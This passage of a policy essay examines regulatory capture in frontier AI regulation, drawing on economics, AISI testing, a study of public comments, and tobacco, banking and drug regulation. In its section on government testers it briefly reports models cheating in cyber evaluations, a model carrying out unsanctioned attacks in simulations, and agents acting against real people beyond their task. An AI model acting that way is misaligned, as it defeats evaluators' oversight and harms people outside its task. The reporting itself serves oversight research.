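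Academic and think-tank critics make a more general case. The free-market R Street Institute warns that Baptist-and-bootlegger coalitions can produce rules that serve established firms even when the public justification is ethical. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that badly designed technology rules benefit a few large companies while spreading the costs thinly over everyone else, so the companies have more reason to organise. He would rely mostly on the existing law of fraud, contract and negligence. That is consistent with his view that capture is normal, but it depends on courts being able to deal with a catastrophe after it has happened.

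### Replies to the entry-barrier argument

Defenders of the proposals can argue that a rule covering only models that cost $100 million or more to train would not apply to the typical start-up. Stigler's own evidence gives them some support, because he found that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government handed out quotas for imported oil in 1959, the smallest refiners got 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%. A legislature that licensed AI developers might be similarly generous to small ones.

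*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives the main answer to this, which is that the frontier moves, so a threshold that covers only the leaders today will later cover much smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Ball would regulate the companies at the frontier instead of models above a fixed size. A legislature could also raise the threshold regularly, but it would have to remember to do so. Anderljung and colleagues also suggested that their threshold might need to fall.

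A second reply is that the cost of training already keeps most firms out. Howard himself puts the cost of GPT-4 at around $100 million. A few million dollars more for testing is unlikely to keep out a developer that can find that sum. The reply is good on money, though how good depends on what compliance really costs. It is weaker on delay, since a six-month wait for a licence hurts a start-up with one product more than it hurts Google. It also fails for requirements that an open-weight developer can't meet at all. Ball accepts this, although he thinks open models probably do more good than harm at present.

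Finally, an argument isn't false because the person making it stands to profit. Whether drinking on Sundays was harmful didn't depend on what the bootleggers earned. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, Meta's dislike of testing is no reason to skip the test. The same applies to the critics. Meta gave its models away and Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, so both had money at stake in defeating licensing, but their arguments still deserve an answer. A financial interest does justify a closer look at the parts of a proposal that would benefit its author financially. In the July paper these would include the restrictions on publishing models openly.

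### Rules that the labs can already meet

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has mostly studied drug regulation, wrote about corrosive capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), which he edited with David Moss. In corrosive capture, firms want the state to regulate less, whereas the firms in Stigler's theory want it to act. They can weaken regulation through the statute, the detailed rules or the enforcement. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation at all, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces a rule's benefits without eliminating them.

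A lab that wants weak rules may still support a proposed law if the alternative might be a stricter one. Suppose a lab already spends $100 million a year on testing and security. A law that requires exactly this would cost it nothing extra, while a stricter law would cost another $200 million. If the lab thinks the stricter law has an even chance of passing, its expected cost is $100 million, and a mild law that prevented the stricter one would save it that amount. So a company can sincerely lobby for a law and still make regulation weaker than it would otherwise have been.

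The mild law could also benefit a lab through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, or by protecting it from lawsuits. Ball's proposal openly offers a bargain of this kind. Developers who choose to have government-authorised private bodies check their practices would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. The proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom among the private bodies. Whether the public benefits depends on whether those bodies demand more than developers would have done anyway.

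People who want more regulation tend to worry about this kind of capture. Howard quotes Marietje Schaake, a policy director at Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center, who imagined the head of JPMorgan telling Congress that banks should write their own rules on money laundering because finance is too complicated for legislators. She wrote that he would be laughed out of the room. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Donald Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulation. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He's Building a God* says more bluntly that Amodei, like every chief executive, wants to write his own rules. Hashim made a similar criticism of Anthropic's draft bill in October 2026.

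Erickson notes in his column that Amodei asked for transparency and audits in his essay but did not mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic more. This is in slight tension with Erickson's claim that audits would crush start-ups, but both could be true, as in the greenwashing that Marcus described to the Senate.

Rules that merely match what the leading labs do can reasonably be defended. A legal duty still binds a company that no longer finds its voluntary policy convenient, and it also covers developers who never adopted such a policy. A modest rule also lets a regulator start collecting the information it would need for a stricter one. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, the result might be weak capture and still be worth having. This defence assumes that somebody later tightens the rule, which may not happen if the mild law makes legislators feel that they have dealt with AI.

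Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* examines whether frontier models should need approval as new medicines do, with the decision depending on required experiments. It gives several reasons why this approach would fit frontier AI badly if a government copied it unchanged, so Carpenter's work does not automatically support the strictest available licence.

### Facts, terms and status

The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole showed in 1991 how much capture depends on what a firm knows. In their model, a legislature pays a regulated firm whose costs are either high or low, say $80 million or $60 million. Only the firm is sure which, but an agency sometimes finds proof. If the agency reports the proof, the legislature can pay the firm no more than necessary. If the agency stays quiet, the legislature has to allow for high costs, and a low-cost firm keeps the difference of up to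 $20 million. That firm would be willing to spend part of the gain to keep the agency quiet, perhaps by giving an official a well-paid job later. The agency can hide evidence but can't invent it, so a high-cost firm has no reason to pay.

In Laffont and Tirole's model, the legislature can counter capture by rewarding the agency for what it finds or by reducing what the firm gains from secrecy. In AI, the secret would be what a model can do or how cheaply a lab could make it safer. On this account, an AI regulator most needs the ability to obtain evidence that a lab would rather withhold. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) recommends reports of harmful incidents and outside audits under government supervision, partly because these let a government check industry's claims without greatly expanding its own staff.

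Too much information can also be a problem. Wendy Wagner, an American legal scholar, introduced the term "information capture" in 2010 for the excessive use of information to gain control over rulemaking. In her account, companies overwhelm an agency with technical comments that it must legally consider. Public-interest groups lack the resources to read them all and drop out, and the agency ends up arguing only with industry. Other writers use the term more loosely for any control over the facts, terms and expertise that regulators depend on. This looser sense fits the 2023 papers better, because two papers are too few to overwhelm a government.

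James Kwak, a law professor, described a still softer influence, which he called cultural capture, in a chapter on the 2008 financial crisis in Carpenter and Moss's book. Regulators are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as their own kind, people of higher status, and people they know socially. This can happen without a bribe or even a bad argument. A young official who admires the engineers at a lab, went to university with two of them and meets them at conferences may find their view of AI more natural than a trade union's. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly warned that licensed companies could dismiss their critics as outsiders who did not understand the technology.

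These ideas explain how a jointly written paper could favour the labs without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose the group asks a lab employee which tests a law should require. She suggests the ones her team runs, because she knows they work. The outside authors have never had access to a frontier model, so they can improve her suggestion but would struggle to propose a different test. The group then drops whatever some members can't accept and publishes the rest in a paper with two dozen authors from a range of institutions. An official who has a few weeks to draft a rule finds in it a definition, a list of tests and a numerical threshold, and has no particular reason to start from nothing. Later critics have to argue against the default the paper set, which is harder than proposing one.

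The choice of words matters in the same way. Howard objects to the July paper's use of "proliferation" for the spread of AI models. He notes that the word usually refers to nuclear weapons, whereas people who copy software normally call it installing or sharing. Readers who accept "proliferation" will probably look for controls instead of asking why anyone should need permission. Stanford HAI similarly argues that there is no obvious or neutral way to turn "dangerous capabilities" into something officials can apply, so a government that adopts the phrase without clear guidance should expect people to apply it differently. In practice, the people running the tests were the first to define it.

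This account describes only what could happen. A default can also spread because it is good, and governments may need the labs' knowledge even if it is slanted. Showing influence would require finding cases where officials kept a lab's term or number although a better one was available.

Soon after the July paper came out, Anderljung replied to a reviewer who had complained that it was unambitious and only half-heartedly suggested licensing. He agreed that something like licensing would be necessary, at least before models were released and ideally before developers trained particularly risky ones, and said that he favoured "more intense versions" of what the paper proposed. He thought the paper's main value was in bringing together a fairly broad coalition from many organisations to argue for regulating frontier models. He accepted that having many co-authors often weakens the recommendations,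 but thought it was still worthwhile. He added that loud calls for regulation from industry can be counterproductive, because people may assume ulterior motives.

His reply counts against the simplest version of the entry-barrier story, since one of the paper's lead authors, who did not work for a lab, wanted stricter rules than the group produced. It fits better with the worry about weak rules, because the need for agreement weakened the text, and some of those who had to agree worked for the companies it covered. The reply does not show whether they were the ones who held out, and academics can be cautious too. The remark about motives can also be read in two ways. It is sensible to find independent people who share a view that would otherwise look like lobbying, but a sceptic would say that those people were lending the labs their credibility.

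### What each account predicts

If any conduct by a lab counts as proof of capture, the theory can't be tested. Critics have come close to making it untestable. The Washington Examiner criticized Anthropic for endorsing new liability costs, while Erickson criticized the company because its chief executive had left liability out. Each complaint may be fair, but it helps to say in advance what each kind of capture would look like.

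| | What the labs would do | What the rules would contain | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry barriers | Support costly, binding duties; resist exemptions for small or open-weight developers | Large fixed costs, or conditions that open-weight developers can't meet | Fewer new developers and higher prices |
| Weak rules | Support regulation in general but oppose specific duties and penalties; prefer a mild law that displaces stricter ones | Duties that match the labs' existing practice, with little power to enforce them | Little change in how the labs behave |
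| Information and status | Offer drafts, data and staff, perhaps in complete sincerity | The labs' own definitions, tests and thresholds, including some that cost them money | Regulators who rely on the labs' evidence and rarely take up outsiders' alternatives |

A lab that lobbies against a strict licence is opposing the entry barrier that Stigler would expect it to want. Asking for a start-up exemption also counts against the entry-barrier account, unless the exemption leaves out the open-weight developers who threaten the lab most. The third row is harder to refute, because a law might use the labs' terms for good reasons. Some conduct would fit none of the rows, such as a lab backing an expensive duty that falls only on itself and its largest competitors.

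Carpenter and Moss set a demanding standard for claiming that capture has happened. They define capture as regulation that is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. An accuser must first set out what the public interest requires, in a form that others can challenge, and then show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. The accuser must also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

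Motive and opportunity are not enough to prove capture by this standard, so neither a list of authors who worked at OpenAI nor a licence that happened to make Google richer would prove it. The standard also requires intent, which excludes much of what Kwak describes, although a rule that officials adopted out of misplaced admiration could do as much harm as one that a lobbyist paid for. With AI, it is difficult even to establish what the public interest requires. Howard thinks it requires wide access to powerful models, while Anderljung thinks it may require the state to approve some of them before anyone trains them. They would disagree about whether a given law had moved toward or away from the public interest before they asked who had pushed it.

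## How far regulators need the labs' expertise

Defenders of the 2023 papers answer the worry about influence by arguing that hardly anybody else knew enough to write them. At the start of 2023, only a few companies were building the most capable models. Their employees had access to new models before the public did, and had built some of the first tests for dangerous capabilities. A government that ignored these people might have written rules that looked strict but did not work.

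Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that getting it to reason in steps could significantly improve its performance. A law that required a single test before release would have missed this. Shevlane and colleagues also warn that tests on a finished model, especially one with safety training, may reveal little about the underlying model, so a rule has to specify which version to test. Anderljung and colleagues say that drawing out a new model's abilities is often an "art", and want outside testers to have experience with the most advanced models. But the GPT-3 example also suggests that having trained a model does not guarantee knowing what it can do.

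The reply is slightly overstated even for 2023, since outside testers from the Alignment Research Center had already tested GPT-4 and Claude. But they could do so before release only because the labs let them.

The argument that regulators need the labs' expertise combines three claims: that the labs hold facts regulators need, that lab staff have to interpret those facts, and that lab staff should help write the recommendations. One can be true without the others. A tax office, for example, needs a company's accounts, but its own inspectors interpret them, and the company does not write the tax code.

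### Facts that only the labs have

Outside testers depend on a lab for access to the model, information about it and time to test it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that testers often get little of each. Most can send the model questions and read its answers, but cannot examine its internal workings. They may not know what data the lab used for training or what its own tests found. Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

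A tester who has only the public version of a model may mistake a safety filter for a lack of ability, and usage caps may prevent the tester from doing enough runs for a statistically meaningful answer. Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce both missed dangers and false alarms. They accept that it could expose trade secrets and take up lab staff's time, but think technical safeguards and practices from other industries can probably address both problems.

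Testers can download and test open-weight models without asking a lab's permission. AISI found that two of these, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A regulator could therefore learn a lot, without any lab's help, about what frontier models could do half a year ago. That information would come too late for a decision about releasing a new model, and AISI cautioned that the finding does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in capability.

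The labs hold facts that regulators need, but they control those facts partly because the law doesn't require them to share. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on the labs' goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British oversight. Parliament could grant these powers without knowing how to train a model.

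### Who can interpret the tests

The claim that only lab staff can interpret the facts has held up less well. AISI was set up in November 2023 and, by its own count, had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025. The British government, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), described AISI's testing team as the largest at any government-backed AI body.

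In December 2026 the institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, which is a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the institute built its harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed an easier range by April, but that range simulated a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, compromised it without human help in every completed run, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The network had no active defenders,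 and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, so the result does not show that they could break into any well-run company.

Public employees designed the test, ran it and explained what it meant, which matters more for the question of expertise. Other AISI work required at least as much judgement. The institute's staff found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. They also showed that a model's measured ability changes when testers let it use more computing power, which affects how to interpret any score, including a lab's own. In September 2026 they reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

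These testers still needed OpenAI's help to run the models with the cyber safeguards disabled, which an ordinary customer cannot do. If a lab withheld such a version, AISI's staff would learn less about what the model could do, however skilled they were. An institute that needs the labs' goodwill may also be careful about how it criticises them. The September finding suggests that AISI can publish unwelcome results, but nobody outside can see what it might have softened.

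Public testers are also still learning to run tests safely. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which AI agents used their internet access to take sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring, then resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October. Several other organisations had similar incidents, so this one does not prove that governments are worse at testing than companies. But it does mean that the necessary expertise includes running the tests securely as well as interpreting the results.

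Britain is also unusual. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, but a government with only a handful of specialists would find it much harder to challenge a lab's account of its own model. The interpretation claim was fairly strong everywhere in 2023. By late 2026 it was weak in Britain, at least for cyber capabilities, but probably still strong in many other places. Lab staff are still worth consulting because they know how they trained a model and can explain odd results, and a government with its own testers can check their answers.

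### What outsiders bring to rulemaking

American federal agencies usually must publish a proposed rule, then invite and consider written comments before issuing the final version. If only industry had the relevant knowledge, its comments should contain most of the evidence. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* by counting the sources that different commenters cite.

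They searched the Federal Register, the US government's journal of official notices, for AI-related terms. From 208 results they selected 40 dockets, which are files for a proposed rule or a request for information. These were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets had drawn 13,698 comments. They removed comments shorter than two pages, which came mostly from individuals, along with duplicates from mass campaigns and files without readable text. This left 2,664 substantive comments.

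A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then extracted the citations from each comment. In a test on passages that the researchers had marked by hand, it found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on their form, and about four in five of its extractions were correct. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. They used fixed rules and academic databases first, then had another model, Claude Opus 5, search the web for the remaining sources. They kept only its high-confidence answers, about half, and classified the rest by hand. In a check of 623 of the answers they kept, 620 were right.

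Long comments naturally cite more, so the statistical model compares comments of equal length. It also allows for differences between dockets and for organisations that comment repeatedly. Its estimates imply the following for a comment of typical length:

| Commenter | Expected number of citations |
|---|---|
| University | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 9.3 |
| Government body | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 |
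| Business | 4.0 |
| Individual | 2.5 |

The differences among the top four groups are not statistically significant, but all four cite significantly more than businesses do. Universities cite research articles at about eight times the business rate. Businesses are not unusual in citing their own work. Of the 38 organisations that account for 55% of all self-citations, 13 are civil society groups and ten are businesses. Tran and colleagues find little support for the view that public comments alone are a means to information capture, in Wagner's sense of overwhelming an agency.

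This is good evidence that a regulator can get published research and legal sources without relying on industry. It is weaker evidence about the frontier labs. The 709 business comments come from all kinds of companies, and a lab's main advantage is knowing facts that nobody has published. If OpenAI describes what happened during a training run, it may cite nothing and still tell an agency more than a university could with ten references. Comparing comments of equal length also removes part of the effect the theory describes, since a company trying to overwhelm an agency would send longer comments. Companies can also leave some of the work to trade associations, which cite legal sources at more than three times the rate businesses do.

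The study covers only the written record, not private meetings, and Tran and colleagues note industry's enormous advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. They also could not measure any effect on final rules, because many of the dockets have not led to regulation. More citations do not necessarily mean more influence. Tran and colleagues describe earlier research on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

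### People who have left the labs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long proposal published in January for outside inspection of AI companies, is a more direct test of whether lab employees have to help write the recommendations. Employees of the three frontier labs made up most of the May 2023 paper's authors and a quarter of the July paper's. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists 48 authors and no frontier lab among their affiliations, which include universities, law schools, think tanks, testing organisations and an insurance company.

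A large group can therefore write a detailed proposal without any current lab employees. It is less clear whether it could do so without anyone who had learned the subject at a lab. Miles Brundage and Cullen O'Keefe signed the July 2023 paper as OpenAI employees. Brundage is the lead author of the 2026 paper and the only one presented as endorsing every claim. Steven Adler, another of the 48, had worked with Jade Leung to organise the February 2023 workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations.

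Leung herself moved into government from OpenAI, where she had co-authored both 2023 papers. By May 2024, AISI had appointed her chief technology officer. The institute had already recruited leaders from DeepMind. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, it has attracted top technical staff although it pays less than the private sector. Some of the independent expertise that weakens the case for relying on the labs therefore came from the labs themselves.

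Former employees no longer take instructions from a lab, but they may still hold its assumptions, have friends there and perhaps own shares in it. One sign of continuity is that at least five people who signed one of the 2023 papers also signed the 2026 one. Three of them, Markus Anderljung, Yoshua Bengio and Robert Trager, had not been at a lab. Outside scrutiny was already one of the July paper's four minimum standards. The July and 2026 papers also share an emphasis on the word "frontier", which some people may think directs attention to the wrong problems.

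On the other hand, Brundage and colleagues write that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", and complain that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. They also want cooling-off periods for people moving between industry and auditing in either direction, whereas the July paper's footnote covered only regulators who leave for a company. A group led by a former OpenAI employee was proposing a restriction on careers like his own, which is evidence against the idea that former staff simply keep promoting their old employer's interests. It is weaker evidence about shared assumptions, and people who leave a lab to work on oversight may well be more critical than those who stay.

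Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date. Someone who left OpenAI before GPT-6 Astra has no inside experience of that model, which can do things GPT-5.6 Sol could not. Hiring them is therefore a poor substitute for continuing access to new models, although it gives a government people who know what to ask for.

Having current lab staff as co-authors was reasonable in 2023, when few others had worked with these models, though it was never strictly necessary. By 2026 the case for it had become weak. AISI now drafts its own recommendations. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) draws on three years of testing to set out which practices the institute considers most urgent. AISI still plans to develop these practices with the companies and is not trying to make them mandatory. Working with industry is sensible if a rule has to function inside a lab,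 but engineers can point out unworkable requirements in public comments on a draft. Everyone can then see what the company asked for, which is hard when its employees helped write the first version.

Only one of the three claims, the one about facts, largely holds up. It supports a legal duty to give public testers access to models and information, but it does not give the labs a special right to decide what the rules should be.

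## Tobacco, banking and drugs: three industries that helped write their rules

Other industries have faced versions of this argument. The cigarette company Philip Morris backed a 2009 American law that let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulate tobacco. Large banks pressed for international rules that let them measure their own risks. Drug companies have negotiated with the FDA over fees and deadlines since 1992, though they did not ask for the 1962 law that made them prove their medicines work.

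All three cases are well documented, and each resembles some part of the AI proposals. People who write about capture tend to choose industries where something went wrong, so these cases can show that a mechanism is real and how it works, but not how often it operates.

### Tobacco

Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, fought FDA regulation to the Supreme Court. In February 2000, a month before it won, it decided to seek regulation from the same agency. *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker, 2009) describes a company in trouble. Between 1990 and 1997 it had fallen from second to 147th in Fortune's ranking of admired corporations. Its shares had lost $83 billion in 1998 and 1999, and the four largest cigarette makers had agreed to a $206 billion settlement with 46 states. The company thought regulation was inevitable and preferred to negotiate while Republicans controlled Congress.

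The company's representatives met congressional staff, helped write legislation and lobbied for it. They publicly criticised two early bills while privately rallying support, so that the company would not seem to be dictating terms. One of its conditions was federal protection from damages in state courts. When a draft left this out, its chief lobbyist told staff that the company would do everything in its power to kill the bill.

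*Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* quotes a 1999 internal Philip Morris presentation that called it "desirable to work with regulators" on open scientific questions, such as which components of smoke matter and how to measure a reduction in harm. AI labs' offers to help define dangerous-capability evaluations are similar in form, whatever the labs' motives.

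Congress passed the law in June 2009. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) criticises it severely but lists many strengths. The FDA gained the power to set standards for tobacco products, restrict their marketing and reduce their nicotine. States regained the power to regulate tobacco advertising, and the law required large graphic warnings on packets.

The law also made substantial concessions to industry. It barred the FDA from banning cigarettes or requiring companies to remove all their nicotine, and it barred states from setting their own product standards. The ban on flavoured cigarettes exempted menthol. Tobacco companies and growers received three nonvoting seats on the committee that advises the FDA on tobacco science. But Philip Morris did not get everything it wanted, because the final law did not affect product-liability claims in state courts.

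Philip Morris's competitors were furious about the bill. A spokesman for R.J. Reynolds, which makes Camel, told Convenience Store News, in *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, that it was the most anti-competitive bill Congress had passed in decades. Oneindia (2007) reported that the bill was nicknamed the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" and that an analyst thought Reynolds feared Camel would be stuck with 10% of the market. Philip Morris had little to fear from a frozen market because, according to the Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’*, it sold 50.4% of American cigarettes in late 2008. Glantz and colleagues argue that even a perfect law would have helped the company by preserving the status quo.

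The approval rules gave established products a further advantage. Products on sale on 15 February 2007 could stay on the market without FDA approval. A company with a newer product usually tried to show that it was "substantially equivalent" to an older one, which was easier than a full application. The FDA had received 3,788 such submissions by January 2013, according to *New Tobacco Products* (2013), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. By late June, the FDA had made a final decision on six of them.

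The delay was easier for a firm with dozens of brands already in the shops than for a newcomer. Companies could sell the 3,165 products whose paperwork had arrived before a deadline in March 2011 unless the FDA rejected them, while the other 623 products had to wait. The FDA had enough money, having spent less than half of the nearly $1.1 billion it had collected in tobacco fees, but it had to hire and train new staff, and the first steps of most reviews took more than a year and a half. It later caught up, resolving 93% of more than 2,500 submissions for products not yet on sale.

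It is hard to find a clear effect on cigarette market shares. The market was already extremely concentrated. *Do Tobacco Companies Have an Incentive to Promote “Harm Reduction” Products?* (Levy, Thirlway and colleagues, 2023) reports that the major companies held over 90% by 2004, and *Mapping of US tobacco industry* reports that the top five held 95% in 2022. But small makers did not disappear. In its *Q2 2026 Earnings* (2026), Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, reports that manufacturers outside the largest three had 16% of retail sales from discount brands alone, up slightly from the year before.

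Reynolds had argued that limits on advertising would entrench the best-known brand. Mirza (2019), in *Advertising Restrictions and Market Concentration in the Cigarette Industry*, tested this idea in 64 countries between 2001 and 2017. She measured concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market shares, which gives 1 for a monopoly and close to 0 for a market of many tiny firms. The index rose by 0.06, from an average of 0.44, in countries that introduced their first advertising ban. The effect was larger in developing countries and absent in developed ones. This weakly supports Reynolds, but there were few changes to learn from because most countries in the sample already had some restriction before 2001.

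The strongest new competition came from vaping, which the FDA did not regulate at first. Levy and colleagues report that the cigarette companies' share of vaping sales in ordinary shops fell from 78% in September 2017 to 25% the following July, as the independent company JUUL took over. They warn that rules that shut out independent firms while protecting cigarette profits could slow the decline in smoking. In May 2026 the FDA loosened its treatment of new vapes and nicotine pouches. Officials told Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice that hundreds more products might reach the market (*Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up*, 2026). As that headline suggests, large companies can gain from looser rules as well as stricter ones. The Associated Press reported in *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) that the change had surprised senior officials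 in the agency's tobacco centre.

The record on health policy is mixed. Glantz and colleagues had feared that the tobacco industry would use its seats on the advisory committee to obstruct it. *Menthol cigarettes and the public health standard* recounts that the committee nevertheless concluded that removing menthol cigarettes from the market would benefit public health. The FDA did not propose a ban until April 2022. Health groups had sued the agency to get an answer to a 2013 petition, according to *The proposed rule of the FDA banning menthol as a characterizing flavor* (Romeo-Stuppy, 2022). The government withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

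Lawsuits by companies including Reynolds and Lorillard, but not Philip Morris, also delayed the graphic warnings. A modelling study, *Estimated Prevalence of Smoking and Smoking-Attributable Mortality Associated With Graphic Health Warnings*, estimated that starting them in 2012 as planned might have averted about a third more smoking-related deaths than a later start.

Tobacco is otherwise a fairly poor comparison for AI. Cigarettes kill many of the people who use them as intended, and in 2006 a federal judge found that Philip Morris and other companies had broken racketeering law by deceiving the public. AI models have large benefits, and lab staff have helped draw attention to their risks. An exemption for existing products would also be worth much less in AI, because a frontier model is out of date within a year or so, while a cigarette brand from 2007 could still sell well ten years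 later. The exemption would matter more if it covered updated versions of old models, because only established labs would have old models to update.

The coalition behind the 2009 tobacco law is a better comparison. Health groups and the market leader supported the law, while smaller companies complained that it would keep them small. Similarly, AI safety researchers and the leading labs were on the same side in 2023.

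### Banking

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money that belongs to its shareholders and absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Regulators set a minimum. Banks usually want to hold less than regulators would like, because capital is expensive and limits how much they can lend. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agreed on the first international minimum in 1988. In simplified form, it was

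capital required = 8% × risk weight × amount lent.

Almost every loan to a company had a risk weight of 100%, so lending to a shaky firm required no more capital than lending to a solid one. The committee published Basel II in 2004 to fix this. It let banks use their own models, once a supervisor had approved them, to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. The bank then put its estimates into a formula the committee had set.

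For €1,000 million of corporate loans, the formula gives these results, assuming that the bank loses 45% of what a defaulting company owes and that the loans last two and a half years:

| Yearly default rate the bank reports | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 70% | €55.7 million |
| 1.0% | 92% | €73.9 million |
| 1.5% | 106% | €84.5 million |
| 2.0% | 115% | €91.9 million |

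Suppose the true rate is 2% and the bank reports 1%. It needs €18 million less capital, a reduction of about a fifth, although its loans are just as risky. Alternatively, it can keep the €91.9 million and lend about €1,244 million in total. This can happen without anyone falsifying a document, because the bank's analysts make many defensible choices, such as which past years to include, and the bank saves money if those choices lower the reported rate.

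Banking associations had campaigned for internal models during the 1990s. Some wanted regulators to accept a bank's model of its whole loan portfolio, but the committee refused and kept control of the formula. Political scientists disagree about how much influence the banks had. Ranjit Lall's *From Failure to Failure* (2012) blames the weaknesses of the rules on the early access that large international banks had. Kevin Young's *Transnational Regulatory Capture?* (2012) found that banks had plenty of access but often failed to get what they asked for.

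The evidence on what happened next is better. According to a brief from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, Germany introduced Basel II in 2007, and its banks could choose between their own models and a more traditional approach that did not rely on them. In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used records of individual loans to study the effects and found that banks systematically reported too little risk. In an earlier version, they put the gap between predicted and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. In the example above, a bank that reported a 1% default rate would therefore hold €10.6 million to €18 million too little capital.

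Even an honest forecast made in 2007 could have been too low, because the financial crisis was about to begin. But two findings suggest that bad luck doesn't fully explain the low forecasts. Banks with more to gain from underreporting risk did more of it. Banks also charged higher interest on loans made under the new approach, even though they reported lower risk for them, so the people pricing the loans apparently knew something that the regulatory model left out.

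The reform also hurt smaller competitors. Behn and colleagues reported in 2014 that large banks' capital requirements fell and that these banks expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that had not introduced models. So the same rule weakened protection for the public and favoured large firms over small ones. The findings cover only one country. They also do not show that the old flat rule was better overall, since it had encouraged banks to pick riskier borrowers among those with the same risk weight.

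In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed that a bank's total requirement under its own models could no longer fall below 72.5% of the standard approach's figure. If the standard approach requires €80 million, this floor is €58 million. It would not have affected the bank in the example, which reported 1% instead of 2%, because that bank still held €73.9 million. A floor prevents extreme results but does little about moderately optimistic estimates, even when many banks make them.

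Of the three industries, banking is the closest to AI labs testing their own models. In both, the company produces the evidence that determines how strictly the regulator treats it. A lab that finds no severe risk in its model can release it sooner and with fewer safeguards. Like a bank's analysts, its staff can reasonably run the test in many ways, since they choose how much computing power to give the model and how long to spend drawing out its abilities. Brundage and colleagues base their distrust of company self-assessment partly on the record in other industries, and the German study is a good example of that record.

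Outsiders can check loan predictions and AI test results in different ways. Behn and colleagues could compare thousands of predictions with what borrowers later did. Severe AI harms are rare, so a regulator might wait years without learning whether the labs' risk estimates were too low. But a second team can repeat a test on the same model, while nobody can repeat a loan under identical conditions. A public testing body with enough access could therefore find underreporting before any harm happened. The German banks are a good reason to check the results that save a lab the most money, though they are not evidence that any lab has distorted its results.

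### Drugs

A 1938 law required American drug companies to submit evidence of safety, but the FDA had only a limited time to object before a company could sell a new drug. That changed because of thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects and deaths in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) calls thalidomide a watershed for drug regulation. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept the drug off the American market by repeatedly asking the company that wanted to sell it for better evidence.

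In October 1962 Congress required companies to show that a new drug is effective as well as safe. The evidence had to come from well-controlled studies, and companies could no longer sell a drug just because the FDA had not objected. Senator Estes Kefauver's campaign for the law began as an attack on high drug prices. Companies influenced what the law left out more than what it contained. They defeated Kefauver's proposal to make them license their patents to competitors, but the thalidomide disaster made the testing requirements very hard to resist.

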